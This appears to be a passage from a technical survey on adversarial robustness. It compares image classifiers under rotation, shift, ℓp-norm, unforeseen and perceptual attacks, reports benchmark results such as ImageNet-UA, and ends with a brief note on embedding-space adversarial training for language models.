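| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| MNIST, random transformations | 99.5% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| MNIST, worst of 10 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, random transformations | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
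| CIFAR-10, worst of 10 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |

On MNIST, the ℓ∞-trained network is far more vulnerable than the ordinary one, and the difference comes from shifts. Under shifts alone, its accuracy is 34.1%, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary network. The two are nearly equal under rotations alone, with 72.0% for the ℓ∞-trained network and 71.0% for the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training makes little difference.

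Rotating a picture causes errors even when its corners stay in the frame. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test with a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view, and an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was still only 6.6%.

PGD can also search for the worst transformation by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the angle and the two shifts, but it does so badly, as these accuracies show.

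| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 200 steps | 79.8% | 81.2% | 62.7% | 33.2% |
| Worst of 10 random transformations | 73.3% | 51.2% | 20.1% | 19.4% |
| Whole grid | 26.0% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 6.0% |

Trying ten random combinations of angle and shift finds more errors than 200 gradient steps on all four networks. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift, they found many low local maxima and, on MNIST, large flat regions. Inside the ℓ∞ ball, by contrast, PGD runs from different starting points end at similar losses. Testing the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network with PGD alone would give an accuracy of 81% instead of 1%.

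### Training against rotations and ℓ∞ changes

Running the whole grid at every update would take too much computation, so Engstrom and colleagues train on the worst of 10 random transformations of each image. This takes about six times as long as ordinary training. At test time, they also classify several slightly transformed copies of the input and return the most common label. With both methods, accuracy on the grid reaches 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet, compared with 31% for an ordinary network on ImageNet.

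Tramèr and Boneh combined this test with ℓ∞ attacks, at radii of 0.3 on MNIST and 4/255 on CIFAR-10. The table gives union accuracy.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 0.2% | 8.7% |
| Rotations and shifts only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Both, avg strategy | 82.9% | 65.2% |
| Both, max strategy | 83.8% | 65.7% |
| Upper limit implied by the specialists | 91.4% | 71.0% |

Joint training works much better here than it did over three norms on MNIST, where union accuracy was only about 50%. A likely reason is that the search for bad rotations doesn't use gradients, so the network cannot lower its training loss by masking gradients. The best networks still fall 5 to 8 points short of the limit.

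On CIFAR-10, part of that gap looks avoidable because rotated pictures have black corners. A network could use them to detect the rotation and switch to a different way of classifying the image. Tramèr and Boneh note that this would give the best possible average over the two attacks, about 77%, but the network trained with the avg strategy reached only 73.0%. They take this as a hint that adversarial training itself has limits.

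They also prove that the two kinds of robustness conflict for some data. As in their earlier example, one strong feature and many weak ones indicate the label, but here the features form a two-dimensional grid. An attacker who shifts the image can hide the strong feature among the weak ones around it. A classifier can resist such shifts by ignoring every position the strong feature could reach, but it then depends on weak features, which an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse.

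With shifts of up to 3 pixels, the strong feature can reach 7 × 7 = 49 positions. For one choice of the other settings, Tramèr and Boneh find one classifier with an error rate below 10% under ℓ∞ attack and another with the same guarantee under shifts, but any single classifier averages at least about 42.5% error over the two attacks. The proof covers only this artificial distribution, and the CIFAR-10 results show a much milder conflict.

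### Mixing two kinds of change

Union accuracy measures robustness to an attacker who uses only one kind of change per image. An affine attack applies two kinds, dividing the budget between them. If a third of the budget goes to rotations and shifts, the attack may rotate an MNIST image by up to 10 degrees, shift it by up to 1 pixel and then make ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.2. Tramèr and Boneh draw random transformations within the reduced limits, run the ℓ∞ attack after each one and keep the worst result.

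These attacks cut the accuracy of the networks trained with the max strategy from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. The attacks try a random sample of transformations, so a more thorough search might reduce accuracy further. Mixing ℓ∞ with ℓ1 changes lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network trained on those two norms by only about 3 points.

The earlier argument about linear classifiers explains why mixing norms adds so little. Halving an ℓ∞ or ℓ1 change halves its effect on the score, so no mixture can move the score further than the stronger of the two changes does at full size. The argument also holds for a network that is linear within both balls around an image.

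Unlike a small ℓ∞ perturbation, a small shift can do as much damage as a large one. Suppose a linear classifier gives an image a score of 1.1. The best ℓ∞ attack lowers the score by 1, and so does moving one informative feature to the next position, so the image is still classified correctly after either attack alone. If the move uses only a tenth of the shift budget, an attacker who combines the two can still use nine tenths of the ℓ∞ budget. This lowers the score by another 0.9, to −0.8, and the classifier makes a mistake.

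Mixing norms can also matter for strongly non-linear classifiers. Tramèr and Boneh construct data on which one such classifier keeps at least 65% accuracy when the attacker must choose either an ℓ∞ or an ℓ1 change, but no classifier exceeds 50% when the attacker can mix the two. The attacker uses a third of the ℓ1 budget to set the strong feature to zero and two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget to centre the weak features on zero, which leaves nothing in the input to indicate the label. The small drop on CIFAR-10 therefore applies to the networks tested, and other designs could behave differently.

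An attacker can combine different kinds of change without dividing the budget between them. Engstrom and colleagues applied ℓ∞ changes on top of the full allowed range of rotations and shifts and found that the losses in accuracy roughly added up.

### Transfer between kinds of attack

Adversarial training can't include every attack that a real attacker could use, so several studies have measured robustness to attacks left out of training. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five kinds of attack at six or seven strengths each, and tested each network on all 32 resulting attacks. Three kinds were ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. The other two were a JPEG attack, which changed the coefficients in which the JPEG format stores an image, and elastic deformation, which warped the image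 smoothly.

Training on strong elastic deformations generally improved accuracy against deformations of that strength but reduced it against all other attacks. Compared with ℓ∞ training, training on ℓ2 changes gave slightly lower accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and higher accuracy against the rest.

The main difficulty is comparing the strength of different kinds of attack. When Kang and colleagues deliberately chose mismatched ranges, the ℓ1 and elastic attacks appeared stronger than they did in the full results. The attacks may also be too weak. Tramèr and Boneh tested Kang and colleagues' ℓ1 attack and found it far less effective than SLIDE, so the reported accuracies under ℓ1 attack are probably too high. Kang and colleagues were also not confident that their elastic attack had fully solved its optimisation problem.

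### Benchmarks of unforeseen attacks

The same group then built a benchmark, ImageNet-UA, described in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019). It reserves six attacks for testing: ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, and optimised versions of fog, snow and Gabor noise (a striped texture laid over the picture). For each attack, the score is a network's total accuracy across six strengths, as a percentage of the total that networks trained on that attack achieve. If those networks total 400 points, a network that totals 200 scores 50. This puts attacks of different difficulty on a similar scale.

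| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | ℓ∞ score | Average score on the six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 2400/255 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ2, 4800/255 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 50.5 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255, and ℓ2, 4800/255 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Moderate ℓ∞ training triples the score on unseen attacks. Increasing the radius from 4/255 to 32/255 raises the ℓ∞ score but lowers the unseen-attack score from 42.3 to 31.8. Lower accuracy on unaltered images cannot fully explain this drop, since the ℓ2-trained network with 68.3% accuracy still scores 50.5. Adding ℓ∞ examples to ℓ2 training doubles the computation and gains almost nothing. Training without adversarial examples can also help. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image edits, raised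 a ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2.

A model can score well on average over six attacks and still fail completely against one of them, and a real attacker would choose that one. Researchers also picked the six attacks by hand, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a good score on them does not guarantee robustness to every conceivable attack.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) expanded the benchmark to 19 attacks in a later version of the paper with the same title. Eight of these attacks form the core test. New attacks overlay wood-grain rings or coloured polygons, reduce the resolution block by block, or shift the colour channels in horizontal bands. Each attack runs PGD on the numbers that control the effect instead of on the pixels. The score is now the unweighted average of the accuracies under the eight core attacks. A study with human participants tested whether images keep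 their meaning at the attack strength used.

The next table shows full ImageNet results. The last column averages the same accuracies without the JPEG attack.

| Network | ℓ∞, 4/255 | All eight attacks | JPEG | Other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞-trained at 8/255 | 38.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 10.4% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2-trained at 5 | 34.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 10.2% |
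| ViT-base, ℓ∞-trained at 4/255 | 57.1% | 25.8% | 52.6% | 22.0% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 21.9% |

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as a stronger baseline than ℓ∞ training. Without the JPEG attack, however, these two ResNet-50 networks are practically equal, so the choice of attacks can decide which training method appears better. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern convolutional network, has no ℓ∞ robustness at this radius but matches the ℓ∞-trained vision transformer on the other seven attacks. Larger models and more training data can thus improve resistance to unusual changes without adversarial training, though none of these networks resists them well.

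### Training with a learned distance

Perceptual adversarial training replaces the pixel norm with a learned measure of similarity. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS, which feeds two images to a trained network and compares the network's internal activations. This network can be the classifier under attack or a separate one. The perturbation set contains every image within a chosen LPIPS distance of the original, and training follows the usual min-max procedure.

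A single set of this kind can include colour changes, small warps and faint noise, as long as the measuring network responds to the altered image much as it did to the original. The paper claims that its method is the first known adversarial training method to generalise to unforeseen attacks without refusing to classify some inputs.

Jiang and Singh later used the paper's unseen attacks to test RAMP, their method for training on several pixel norms. RAMP had a union accuracy of 26.1%, so it failed on almost three quarters of the images when the attacker could choose among these attacks. Its average accuracy was 75.5% on ordinary corruptions such as blur, which are not optimised against the network.

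The main objection to perceptual training is that the distance comes from a neural network, which can have adversarial examples of its own. An attack may find an image that is close to the original under LPIPS but in which people see a different object, and harmless changes may fall outside the perturbation set. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues proved that building a distance that always matches human labels would be as hard as building a perfect classifier. If the distance comes from the classifier being trained, the perturbation set changes during training, which makes it harder to state what the finished network should withstand.

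### Language models

Adversarial training for language models has a similar mismatch between the changes used in training and those made in real attacks. A language model turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. A trainer can run PGD on the embeddings as if they were pixels, teaching the model to behave properly after any change within a small radius. But someone who can only type text cannot produce most of the points in this ball, because each token has one fixed embedding. Text changes can also fall outside the ball. Suppose a word's embedding is (1.0, 0.0) and the radius is 0.2. A synonym at (1.1, 0.1) is inside the ball, but one at (0.2, 0.9) is far outside. Adding a word lengthens the input, which changing the existing embeddings cannot do. Training on embeddings may still help against altered text if the model learns to ignore the kinds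 of change that rewording causes. The embedding radius doesn't show whether it helps, so a test has to attack the text itself.
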